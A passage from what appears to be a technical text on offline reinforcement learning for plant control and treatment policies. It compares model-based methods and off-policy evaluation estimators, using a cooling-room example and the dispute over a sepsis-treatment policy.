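CQL has done better in building control. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated mixed-use building and a simulated two-zone data centre. When the log included the full training history of an online learner, even ordinary online methods learned well. When the log came from a trained controller with noise in only 10% of steps, the ordinary methods did much worse, while CQL, BCQ and TD3+BC still performed well. CQL generally did best. TD3+BC lagged even with a stronger imitation term, and the team suspected that squared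 distance was a poor measure of closeness for these actions.

They also varied the amount of noise added to the logged actions. CQL learned best when 5 to 20% of actions had noise added in the data centre, depending on the size of the noise, and 30 to 50% in the mixed-use building. The noise made operation slightly worse but improved the log by including alternative actions to compare. Cutting the data from a million records to 100,000 made little difference.

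However, the logs came from a controller that had already learned online in the simulator and used its equipment better than the rule-based one. The experiment shows that CQL can recover good control from a good, slightly varied log, but not that it can do as well from the records of a rule-based controller, which is what most buildings have.

### Choosing a method

Benchmark results vary too much to identify a single best method, so the choice should start from the log. The log's quality determines how much a policy can gain by departing from the common actions, and its coverage determines how far the policy can safely depart from them. The type of action also rules out some methods before training.

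TD3+BC penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action, which makes little sense for a choice between pump A and pump B, where distance has no meaning. It can also fail with continuous actions. If half the operators run a fan at 20% and the other half at 80%, the penalty pulls the policy towards 50%, a speed that nobody used. BCQ's generator can represent both speeds, and so can IQL if its policy network can give high probability to two separate values.

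| The log | A sensible first choice | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, consistent operators | Cloning | Drift into states that are not in the log |
| A good controller with small variations and continuous actions | TD3+BC with a small α | Outputs between two separate habits |
| Operators of mixed skill, with good actions in the minority | IQL, with τ and β high enough to favour the better actions | Hidden confounding, which can make an action look better than it is |
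| A short list of actions, each tried in most states | CQL, or BCQ with a threshold | Good but uncommon actions below the threshold |
| Wide variation in actions, with reliable tests before use | CQL with moderate α | Sudden failures on particular tasks, as in insulin dosing |

In each case it's worth also training a behavior clone and listing the states where the two policies disagree most. Engineers can review a few dozen of these states by hand. The records can support the change if the log has both actions in those states. If it has only one, the learned policy is relying on its model, and the restriction to logged actions has failed.

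When a log comes from a fixed rule that always gives the same action in the same state, these methods have almost no alternative actions to compare. They can copy the rule or use actions from nearby states, though those actions may not transfer. A real improvement then requires knowledge from outside the log, such as a simulator or the physics of the plant.

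## Using learned simulators and physical knowledge beyond the log

A learned simulator is a model of how a plant responds to actions, fitted to the plant's log. It can generate records of situations that the operators never created, which can be used to train a policy. For actions missing from the log, however, these records depend on the model's assumptions rather than on data from the plant. Engineers can limit the resulting errors by restricting where the policy relies on the model, or they can use physical knowledge to improve the assumptions.

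### Practice data and model exploitation

A *dynamics model* takes a state and an action and gives a probability for each possible next state. Engineers fit it like any other prediction model, by making the logged outcomes as likely as possible:

minimise over T: average over the log of −ln T(s′ | s, a)

To generate practice data, the computer starts from a logged state, uses the current policy to select an action, samples the next state from the model, and repeats. Each simulated run is called a *rollout*. The learner then trains on a mixture of logged and simulated transitions.

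Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, describe the main danger, *model exploitation*, in which a policy chooses actions because the model wrongly predicts high rewards for them. Training searches for high predicted rewards, so it tends to find the model's largest overestimates.

Suppose an engineer models the chance that the cooling room will be hot at the next step as the sum of a state term and an action term. In the log, that chance is 10% for low fan in a normal room and zero for full fan in either state. The model therefore predicts 10% for low fan in a hot room, with a reward of −1 and no shutdowns. Rollouts then add thousands of records in which low fan cools a hot room nine times out of ten. A learner that starts every Q-value at −1,000 avoids low fan in a hot room if it trains on the log alone. With the simulated records, it learns a value of −10 and always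 runs the fan on low.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots in learned models without any safeguard. The policies did about as well as those from early methods such as BCQ. But for three of the robots, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of further training. An engineer who watched only the scores in the learned models would probably have missed this drop, because training keeps pushing those scores up.

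### Uncertainty penalties and halt states

Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for later work. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised score in the model never exceeds its true score in the plant. The learned policy then falls short of any comparison policy by at most 2λ times the total error that the comparison policy accumulates in the model. That total should be small for the operators' own policy, so the learned policy should perform nearly as well as theirs or better.

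When u measures error on a scale from 0 to 1, a sufficient λ is γ × r_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible absolute value of a reward. In the cooling room, this gives 27 if engineers take r_max from the logged rewards, which go no lower than −3, but 1,809 if they know that a shutdown step has a reward of −201.

Nobody can calculate a guaranteed u for a real plant. Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and use the largest standard deviation as u, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. This estimate also mixes randomness in the plant with ignorance about the plant. In the additive cooling-room model, the standard deviation of the next state is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 for low fan in either state and zero for full fan. The best penalised policy always uses low fan when λ is below about 6.7 and always uses full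 fan above that, so no value of λ produces the policy worth −11.65.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes u as typically the disagreement between networks, which separates ignorance from randomness better. Measuring disagreement would not help here either, because additive models fitted to a long log all make the same predictions.

MOReL uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and find the largest gap between any two of their predictions. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the simulated process moves to a permanent *halt state*, where every step has a reward of −κ. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar conditions.

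The halt penalty has to suit the scale of the rewards. In the cooling room, halting after low fan in a hot room is worth −1 − 9κ, compared with −13.49 for full fan. If κ is below about 1.4, halting is worth more, so the policy heads for the gap in the log. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the halt state but gives it a reward of zero, which would make the policy strongly favor the gap in any plant whose reward is a negative cost. Published descriptions also do not always match what researchers ran. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found no halt state in the code released for MOReL.

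The best early evidence for going beyond the log came from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues took records of a half-cheetah learning to run and recomputed the rewards to favour jumping. The best run in the log scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, a model-based method without MOPO's penalty scored 2,971, and the best model-free method scored 1,070.

MOPO does much worse on narrow data. In tests by Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (*Look Beneath the Surface*, 2023), it scored 16.2, 1.4 and 0.1 on expert data for three robots, while behaviour cloning scored 108.0, 92.2 and 107.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the log contains the expert's actions.

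### DeepThermal's simulator and filters

DeepThermal, the combustion controller for coal plants, combines a simulator with several checks on its output. Zhan and colleagues merged data from more than 800 sensors and about 100 control settings into 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. Records taken every 20 to 30 seconds over one to two years of operation gave them one to two million records.

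The simulator is a recurrent network with three blocks, one each for grinding the coal, burning it and circulating the steam. The grinding block also receives outside conditions, such as air temperature and the chemistry of the coal. Its internal memory feeds the burning block, which feeds the steam block. This order follows the physical process, and the memory can partly make up for missing readings from places too hot for sensors. During training, the network sometimes receives its own predictions as inputs, so that it learns to handle its own errors over longer rollouts.

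The simulator's mean absolute error was 0.00155, compared with 0.0250 for an ordinary recurrent network. Zhan and colleagues also list root-mean-square errors of 0.00065 and 0.0017, but those labels must be wrong, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the mean absolute error of the same predictions. If the figures are mean squared errors, their square roots are 0.026 and 0.041, a much smaller improvement than in mean absolute error. In that case, the simulator is usually very accurate but occasionally far off.

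To detect unreliable predictions, DeepThermal uses a *sensitivity filter*, which adds small random noise to a simulated state and action several times and measures how much the prediction varies. If the variation exceeds a chosen percentile of the values found in the log, DeepThermal discards the record. The filter catches erratic predictions but misses those that are smooth and wrong, such as those of the additive cooling-room model. If a network's output does not depend on a setting, as in the early chiller models, it would show no variation when noise changes that setting. The filter may also discard correct predictions near a trip point, where a small change in temperature does change the outcome.

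A *density filter* then uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs records, to estimate how common each remaining combination of state and action is in the log. Records that score above a threshold enter training unchanged. The filter catches unfamiliar combinations that the simulator predicts smoothly, but it easily lets through a familiar combination with a hazard that the log doesn't record.

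DeepThermal keeps the less common records and reduces their reward:

penalised reward = r / (1 + κ × (threshold − density))

The reduction lets the policy use unfamiliar actions if their predicted benefit is large enough, but the formula works only for positive rewards, which DeepThermal has. Dividing a reward of −1 by 2 raises it to −0.5, so the formula would encourage unfamiliar actions in the cooling room. Dividing a positive reward can only move it towards zero, so this penalty cannot represent a loss as large as a shutdown.

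The formula also leaves the constraint cost unchanged. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar action keeps the pressure within its limits, the learner uses that prediction without adjustment. Zhan and colleagues do take some care with costs. They train two networks to estimate future reward and use the lower estimate, but they use only one network for cost, because taking the lower of two cost estimates would be too optimistic.

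They tested the filters' settings on the simulated half-cheetah. Keeping records up to the 70th percentile of sensitivity worked better than stopping at the 40th on varied data, but the stricter cutoff worked better on narrower data. The best density threshold was also stricter on narrower data, at 40% compared with 10% on varied data. A plant with a narrow log should therefore rely less on its simulator. These tests varied the thresholds on a robot, so they do not show how much each filter contributed in the power plants.

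### The data-centre graph and the reverse model

In the data-centre cooling system, Zhan and colleagues use the dynamics model to turn each state and action into a compact numerical code, from which another network estimates the Q-value. They also use the model to check the policy's proposed actions. They do not train the policy on model rollouts.

The model represents the server room as a graph whose nodes are the sensors and cooling units. Links connect each sensor to neighbouring sensors and nearby cooling units. The model updates each node using information from the nodes linked to it, so it doesn't have to learn from limited data that a fan mostly affects the air around it. It takes server power and the temperature of the incoming water as separate inputs, because the cooling units can't control them.

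The model also has to work in both directions. A forward model f predicts the change in the coded state z when the controller takes the coded action a. A reverse model g starts from the next state and the same action and predicts the change back. Training penalises any mismatch:

mismatch = (f(z, a) + g(z + f(z, a), a))²

Suppose, using plain temperatures instead of codes, that the forward model predicts cooling from 26°C to 25°C, a change of −1. The reverse model should then give +1 from 25°C. If it gives +0.4, the mismatch is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. The policy maximizes the TD3+BC objective minus this mismatch, which penalizes actions on which the two models disagree.

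Removing the graph increased the model's prediction errors on data from one of the server rooms, especially for predictions several steps ahead. Removing the forward-reverse requirement had a similar effect. The team also trained policies with and without that requirement and ran each for six hours at low and at high load on the small test rig. The policy trained with it saved considerably more energy at both loads. The rig has only one cooling unit, so the team could not use it to test whether the graph helps to coordinate several. The prediction tests used only the existing controllers' records, so they could not measure the model's accuracy for unlogged actions.

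### When physical structure supports extrapolation

Every model's predictions about unlogged actions depend on assumptions. A generic network in effect relies on similar inputs giving similar outputs, and its design and training determine what counts as similar. Physics can provide a basis for prediction that doesn't come from the log. For example, the same heat balance governs a room at 22°C and at 32°C, so records at 22°C can help estimate quantities, such as heat capacity, that also apply at 32°C.

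Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation with their forward-reverse method on a simulated walker. They deleted all the high-speed records and trained on the rest. Older methods did poorly, but the new method produced policies that walked at speeds missing from the data. It also needed far less data. With 10,000 expert records instead of a million, it scored 102.2, compared with 41.6 for CQL and 12.6 for IQL. On the full datasets it often scored below other methods, and they accept that the added structure makes it harder for the model to fit fine detail.

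A model with correct physics may still leave out the harm. Suppose an engineer adds to the cooling-room model the rule that low fan never cools a hot room. The model now predicts the temperature correctly, but each step still has a reward of −1, so always running the fan on low still has an estimated value of −10. The engineer also has to add the risk of a shutdown. A rough figure is enough, because full fan is the better choice in a hot room if the risk is above about one in 540 per step, and the true risk is one in five.

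The assumption of reversibility needs the same scrutiny. Strict reversibility, or *time-reversal symmetry*, means that a process run backwards obeys the same laws. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with position, momentum and force. For a pendulum without friction, reversing the momentum sends it back along its path. Heat passing from servers to cooler air does not return by itself, so a cooling system lacks this symmetry. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when Barkley and colleagues added reversed transitions to the training data, performance improved in reversible systems but fell where the symmetry failed.

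Cheng and colleagues recognise that friction and irreversible actions break the strict form, so they and the data-centre team use a weaker one. It requires only that the next state and the action just taken determine the previous state. They describe this condition as almost universal, which seems to be an overstatement.

Ordinary heat loss can satisfy the weaker condition, but it makes reverse prediction very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a room's excess temperature halves at each step. Going back one step doubles the excess, along with any error in measuring it. Over ten steps, an error of 0.1°C grows to about 102°C.

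The condition fails completely when different states lead to the same next state. In the cooling room, full fan leads to a normal room from either state. In the logged cases where full fan was followed by a normal room, the room was already normal 53% of the time and hot 47% of the time, and a reverse model cannot determine which. The mismatch would lower the score of full fan in a hot room, where it is the only safe action. The problem would be milder in a real room, because continuous temperature readings usually still depend partly on the earlier state.

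The check can fail when equipment breaks. If the log contains no failures, the forward and reverse models both learn only normal operation and may agree on a wrong prediction. For example, after a fan belt breaks, the graph still links that fan to the nearby sensors, and the model still predicts cooling when the controller raises the fan speed.

### The dispute over caution

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy often should not avoid what the log doesn't cover. Cautious methods, in effect, choose the policy that does best under the worst model consistent with the log. Ni and colleagues instead choose the one that does best on average over many plausible models, and they let it adapt once it is running.

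They illustrate the idea with two slot machines and 100 plays. The log covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A policy with a large enough penalty never tries the second machine. Their policy tries it briefly and then stays with whichever machine pays more. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

For harder tasks, their method, NEUBAY, works as follows:

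1. Train 100 networks on the log to predict the next state and reward.
2. Start each rollout from a logged history and use one network throughout.
3. Stop when the run ends or when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log.
4. Train a policy with a memory of the whole run, so that it can infer from results how the plant behaves and change its actions.

Ni and colleagues favour long rollouts, often 64 to 512 steps, whereas earlier methods kept them short to limit the build-up of model errors. Long rollouts reduce the weight of the estimated Q-value, the part of the training target most prone to overestimation. After H simulated steps, the target is the sum of the discounted rewards plus γ^H times this estimate. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate has a weight of 59% after five steps and about 0.1% after 64. To keep long rollouts stable, they use layer normalisation, which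 rescales the networks' internal signals at each step.

Ni explains in *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* that when a rollout stops, the learner still adds an estimated future value at the cut-off. The policy therefore receives no penalty for reaching that point, unlike in MOReL, where halting a rollout carries a penalty.

The average scores are competitive but not the best:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best cautious competitor |
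|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot-arm tasks (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

In the last two rows, the competitor is the best method that also learns a dynamics model. NEUBAY set new records on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 low-quality datasets, five of the seven with moderate quality and coverage, and only three of the 15 with moderate quality and narrow coverage. Logs from a plant's fixed controller usually resemble that last group.

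Tests of single components support parts of the argument. When rollouts stopped at the 90th percentile of logged disagreement instead of the maximum, the D4RL walking average fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the Q-values were far too high. Adding a strong penalty lowered the average from 80.1 to 57.4, and a weak one hardly changed it, but on one medium-quality hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Memory added about four points on D4RL. The case for adaptation is weakest on NeoRL, which was built to resemble working logs, because a policy without memory did slightly better there, 66.8 against 64.7.

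Two features of the tests also favour the method. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, as their competitors did. They also assumed that the learner knows the rule for when a run ends, which for a walking robot is the definition of a fall. In a plant, the rule would include the conditions that cause a shutdown, which may be missing from the log.

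In the cooling room example, an adaptive policy can learn from one trial of low fan in a hot room whether the room is the harmless or the dangerous version, because only the harmless one returns to normal. If the room is harmless, the trial and the better policy that follows gain 3.49. If it is dangerous, the trial loses 37.22 on average, even if the policy never repeats it. Trying low fan is therefore worthwhile if the chance of danger is below about 8.6%, compared with 2.6% for a policy that cannot adapt.

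However, the size of the first loss matters more than the ability to learn from it. If the penalty for a shutdown were 100,000 instead of 200, a trial would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were below about one in 5,700. The policy also needs a reasonable estimate of that chance. If all 100 networks learn from a log without shutdowns, they may all predict that low fan is harmless, and their average would then give the danger no weight.

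Ni accepts caution for policies that are deployed without adapting, and in fields such as healthcare and finance, where trying an unseen action may be unacceptable. Ni and colleagues also suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether caution should be the default. Other researchers have kept it for physical equipment. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to policies for real robots.

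Rigter and colleagues argue that a policy should avoid bad outcomes whether the risk comes from missing data or from chance. Their method pools the next states that several networks predict and gives more weight to the worst ones, for example by using CVaR. Disagreement between the networks and randomness in the plant both make the worst predictions worse, so the same calculation steers the policy away from both kinds of risk. The method can't account for a harm that none of the networks predicts.

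Penalties are the better default for a plant with a narrow log, but the choice can depend on the action. Raising a water temperature by half a degree for five minutes is usually easy to reverse, and an adaptive policy could learn from the result. Turning off the only running pump could cause damage before the policy can make another decision.

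## Estimating a policy's performance before it runs

Training usually produces many candidate policies, from different methods, settings and random starts. Engineers need to know roughly how well a policy would perform before it controls equipment. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the same incomplete log that the learner used, so several estimates can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

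### Why prediction error doesn't measure performance

In ordinary machine learning, engineers set some records aside and trust the model that predicts them best. The equivalent for a value model is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and its target, r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the new policy's choice. As van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain, its average has two parts:

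average squared error = average of (Q(s, a) − expected target)² + average variance of the target

The first part, the squared *Bellman error*, is zero for the true values. The second part, the variance of the target, is larger when Q differs more between the possible next states. The measure is therefore biased towards value models that are too flat.

The policy that always runs the cooling-room fan on low has a true value of −74.62 from a normal room and −146.43 from a hot one, but the additive model gives −10 for both. After low fan in a normal room, the target under the true values is −68.16 if the room stays normal and −132.79 if it turns hot, so the squared error averages about 376. Under the additive model the target is always −10, so the error is zero. Comparing these errors on held-out records would therefore lead to choosing the additive model, which is false. Measuring the Bellman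 error alone would not help, because it is zero for both models at every logged state-action pair.

### Reweighting the logged runs

*Importance sampling* avoids value models. It uses the runs in which the operators happened to act as the new policy would, and gives them extra weight to make up for their rarity. The weight of a run is a product over its steps:

W = product over t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_log(aₜ | sₜ)

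If Gᵢ is the discounted total reward of run i, the ordinary and weighted estimates from n runs are:

ordinary = (1/n) × Σ WᵢGᵢ

weighted = Σ WᵢGᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

The ordinary estimate is correct on average but can vary enormously. The weighted estimate usually varies much less but is somewhat biased in small samples. Both need whole runs, the probability of each logged action, and a log in which every action the new policy might take had some chance of appearing.

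The best cooling-room policy uses low fan in a normal room and full fan in a hot one. The operators chose low fan in 90% of normal steps, so the probability that they match the policy every time over 100 visits to the normal state is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. A matching run gets a weight of about 37,600, and every other run gets zero. A log of 10,000 such runs has a 77% chance of containing no match. The ordinary estimate is then zero, which is better than any policy can achieve in this room, and the weighted estimate is undefined because it divides zero by zero. With one match, the ordinary estimate is about −44, while the true value is −11.65. These errors occur even though the policy's coverage ratio is only 1.10.

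Jiang and Xie show that the error can grow with the square root of Cᴴ/n, where C is the largest ratio at a single step and H is the number of steps. The method therefore suits policies whose actions stay very close to those in the log. If the operators had used low fan 99% of the time, 37% of 100-visit runs would match the policy throughout, each with a weight of only 2.7.

A common measure of how much data an estimate really uses is the *effective sample size*:

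effective sample size = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ²

With equal weights it is the number of runs. If one run has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

Engineers can reduce the problem by weighting each reward using only the steps up to that point, since later actions can't affect it. For the best cooling-room policy, this *per-decision* estimate has a standard error of about 0.11 with 10,000 long runs, easily small enough to distinguish the policy's value of −11.65 from the operators' −13.35. The method works here because discounting shrinks late rewards faster than their weights grow. At a discount of 0.99, the weights would grow faster than the rewards shrink, and the variance would rise without limit as runs got longer.

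Another approach weights individual records by the ratios from the coverage section. For this policy, none of those ratios exceeds 1.10. The ratios are unknown for a working plant, so methods such as DualDICE estimate them from the log.

Operators' action probabilities are also unknown in most plants, so engineers have to estimate them with a fitted model. A rule-based controller poses a worse problem because it always takes the same action in a given state. Importance sampling can then evaluate only policies that choose the controller's action in every state they reach.

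### Value models and simulated runs

*Fitted Q evaluation* is fitted Q iteration without the maximum. Each round fits a new model to these targets:

target = r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′), summed over the actions a′

The estimate is the final model's value for the policy's actions in the starting states. The method needs only separate transitions and no action probabilities, but the log has to cover the state-action pairs the policy visits, and the value model has to be able to represent the targets in every round. Jiang and Xie point out that fitted Q evaluation also has its own settings, such as network size, and that the log provides no simple way to choose those either.

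A learned dynamics model gives a second kind of estimate, the average discounted total over M rollouts of the policy:

estimate = (1/M) × Σ over runs of Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ)

The model has to be accurate wherever the policy goes, including after many steps of its own predictions.

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a value model and uses logged rewards to correct it. Working backwards from the end of each run, it calculates:

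Dₜ = V(sₜ) + [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_log(aₜ | sₜ)] × (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ))

Here V(s) is the value model's average Q-value under the new policy, and the estimate is the average of D at the first step. If the log supports the policy's actions, the estimate is correct on average when either the value model or the action probabilities are right. A good value model also makes the corrections small, which reduces the variance. The method requires a value model in addition to everything importance sampling requires.

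### Four estimators, one wrong answer

All these methods can evaluate the best cooling-room policy, but the always-low policy's weight in a hot room is 1 divided by 0, which is undefined. Software may never report this, because the log contains no record of low fan in a hot room and so the software never performs the division. Every run in which the room turned hot shows full fan, which the always-low policy would never choose, so the run gets a weight of zero.

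Suppose the log has 10,000 runs of 20 steps. Only the runs that show low fan throughout and never turn hot count toward the estimate, and there are about 164 of them. Each has a total reward of −8.78, which is 20 steps at −1 after discounting, but the policy's true value over 20 steps is −71.6. The effective sample size is 164, which is large enough to raise no concern. The average weight does reveal the problem, because it is only about 0.135 when it should be close to 1.

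| Method | Best policy | Always low |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −11.65 | −74.62 |
| Weighted importance sampling, per decision | About −11.65 | About −10 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, additive model | −11.65 | −10 |
| Runs in an additive dynamics model | −11.65 | −10 |
| Doubly robust, additive value model | −11.65 | −10 |

Fitted Q evaluation returns the same false −10 that misled the learner, for the same reason. If an engineer trains with one additive model and evaluates with another, both rely on the same assumption, so their agreement is not an independent check. The doubly robust correction doesn't help either, because it is zero at every step. At normal steps the false values fit the records perfectly, and at hot steps the weight is zero. Every run gives exactly −10, so a confidence interval would have zero width. An engineer who picked the policy with the highest estimate would choose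 the one that causes shutdowns.

### Choosing settings without live trials

Engineers often only need to rank candidate policies, and an estimator can do this well even if its values are too high or too low. But rankings estimated from logs have also been unreliable. In the NeoRL benchmark described earlier, CQL fell from first place to below behaviour cloning when its settings had to be chosen using such rankings.

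Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offer two methods that use no live trials. The first, SOReL, trains an ensemble of dynamics models and learns a policy that does well on average across them. It estimates the policy's performance as the median total reward over simulated runs, and the spread of those rewards shows the uncertainty. SOReL chooses model settings that give a small prediction error on the log and a similar amount of disagreement between models. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the models are overconfident. SOReL then picks the policy settings with the highest median reward.

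On simulated robots, SOReL's performance estimates were off by an average of 120 for the half-cheetah and 70 for the hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q evaluation. The half-cheetah average leaves out dataset sizes at which SOReL's own check had failed. Fellows and colleagues had collected these datasets to cover a wide range of behaviour, so logs from a single controller would be a harder test.

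The second method, TOReL, uses the same kind of ensemble to rank settings for other learning methods, including IQL and MOPO. Fellows and colleagues counted the tasks on which each estimator's scores had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true performance:

| Estimator | Tasks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| TOReL | 6 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 4 |
| Doubly robust | 1 |
| Importance sampling | 1 |
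| DualDICE | 0 |

The older estimators used settings that earlier researchers had tuned with live runs, an advantage they wouldn't have at a plant. TOReL still had no strong correlation on four of the ten tasks. When it works, it can save a lot of testing. On four tasks, a search that tried policies live needed 5,000 to 36,000 extra steps to match TOReL's choice. At five minutes a step, that would take 17 to 125 days of plant operation.

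SOReL's check uses prediction errors on logged records, so it can't measure errors on pairs missing from the logs. Additive models of the cooling room, which all make the same predictions, would pass the check and rank the always-low policy first.

Van der Laan and colleagues address the choice between value models. They start from the fact that the true values have errors that average to zero, however one weights the logged pairs. Their method therefore multiplies each candidate's errors by its difference from another candidate and averages the result:

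average of [Qᵢ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, a)] × [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, a′)]

Positive and negative errors can cancel, so random variation in the target no longer penalizes a correct model. The method subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of the difference, then picks the candidate whose worst result is smallest. On hopper tasks, it often chose more accurately than a similar earlier tournament. On a broader benchmark, the two methods differed little compared with the errors that remained. In the cooling room, both the true and the false values of always-low would pass every such test, because no record in the log contradicts either.

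The closest industrial evidence comes from a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built models of the plant from a week of logs, with 142 variables recorded every second. They wanted to choose the learning rate of a program that predicts future sensor readings. Two neural networks trained to predict the next second tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. Models that looked up the most similar moments in the log and replayed what followed stayed realistic for much longer and mostly ranked the learning rates correctly.

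The program only made predictions and never acted on the plant, so the test provides no evidence of how well such models would rank controllers.

### The sepsis-treatment policy

The best-known dispute over off-policy evaluation concerns a policy for treating sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a system that learned doses from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 actions, with one decision every four hours. The system received a reward of 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

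The team built 500 versions and used weighted importance sampling to choose one. On 79,073 admissions at other hospitals, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring discounting, that would mean a fall in deaths from about 22% to 8%. This is a very large effect for a condition in which, according to the team, attempts at new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. The team also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's advice.

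News coverage presented this as a success. Digital Health reported that the system matched or beat doctors' decisions 98% of the time. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the team planned trials in British hospitals and a commercial product.

The comparison of matched patients is weak evidence. In the test hospitals, clinicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the system would have given them 30% of the time. If those figures cover the same records, then at least 53% of the time the clinicians gave no vasopressors and the system would have given none either. Doses matched 58% of the time, so most matches must have been cases where both doses were zero. Such patients are less ill to begin with, and the records may not capture all of that difference, which is the hidden confounding described earlier.

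Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the main estimate in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noted that in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whom the system would have treated differently. Deaths among very sick patients then count against the doctors but hardly affect the system's score.

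They also tried to re-create the system with one-hour time steps, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, their version recommended neither treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug score is misleading, because the estimate for that policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explains their system's score, since the system recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. They objected that the re-creation used a different model and a small, unusual group of patients, and that one patient's case is weak evidence. They pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors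 had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

The objections to the re-creation are fair, and the critics' single patient is weak evidence about the original system. The defence of the main estimate is less convincing. The estimator gave a high score to a policy that would kill patients, so it can fail badly on these data. The learned policy differs from that policy, but this doesn't show that its score is right.

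Support above 5% at each step is also a weak standard. Patients' records averaged about 14 steps, so even if doctors took the recommended action half the time, they would match all 14 recommendations for only one patient in 16,384, or about five of the 79,073. The reply includes a simulation that predicted mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%, but it simulated the doctors' own decisions. It therefore tests how well the model describes past care and provides no evidence about a different policy.

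Later work has confirmed that evaluating a policy before it runs is difficult. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022) notes that a policy of withholding treatment from every critical patient could score very high, and that nobody knows the true probabilities with which doctors choose treatments. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described a "severe evaluation challenge". Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications*, report that most treatment studies used learning methods already known to do poorly on fixed data.

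*Smart Imitator* (2025) reports effective sample sizes for several sepsis policies, which makes the problem visible. In these selected results, NFQ and D3QN are older Q-learning methods and SI-S2 is the new one:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Importance-sampling score | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.36% |
| NFQ | 80 | 12.80 | 16.04% |
| D3QN | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.76% |
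| SI-S2 | 860 | 20.40 | 11.87% |

The effective sample size is about 2% of the doctors' for the best-scoring policy and 0.2% for NFQ. The two measures also conflict, since D3QN scores far below the doctors on importance sampling but has a much lower estimated mortality.

As of 2026, the field's results are still promising estimates. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises doctors to treat most outputs of AI systems for sepsis care as hypotheses, and calls for testing the systems on new patients before they guide treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studies how doctors use such advice by comparing critical-care physicians' choices with expert ratings of each possible treatment. This method avoids relying on importance sampling alone, though expert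 ratings are not patient outcomes.

### A checklist for judging a reported estimate

The same questions apply to a hospital policy and a plant controller:

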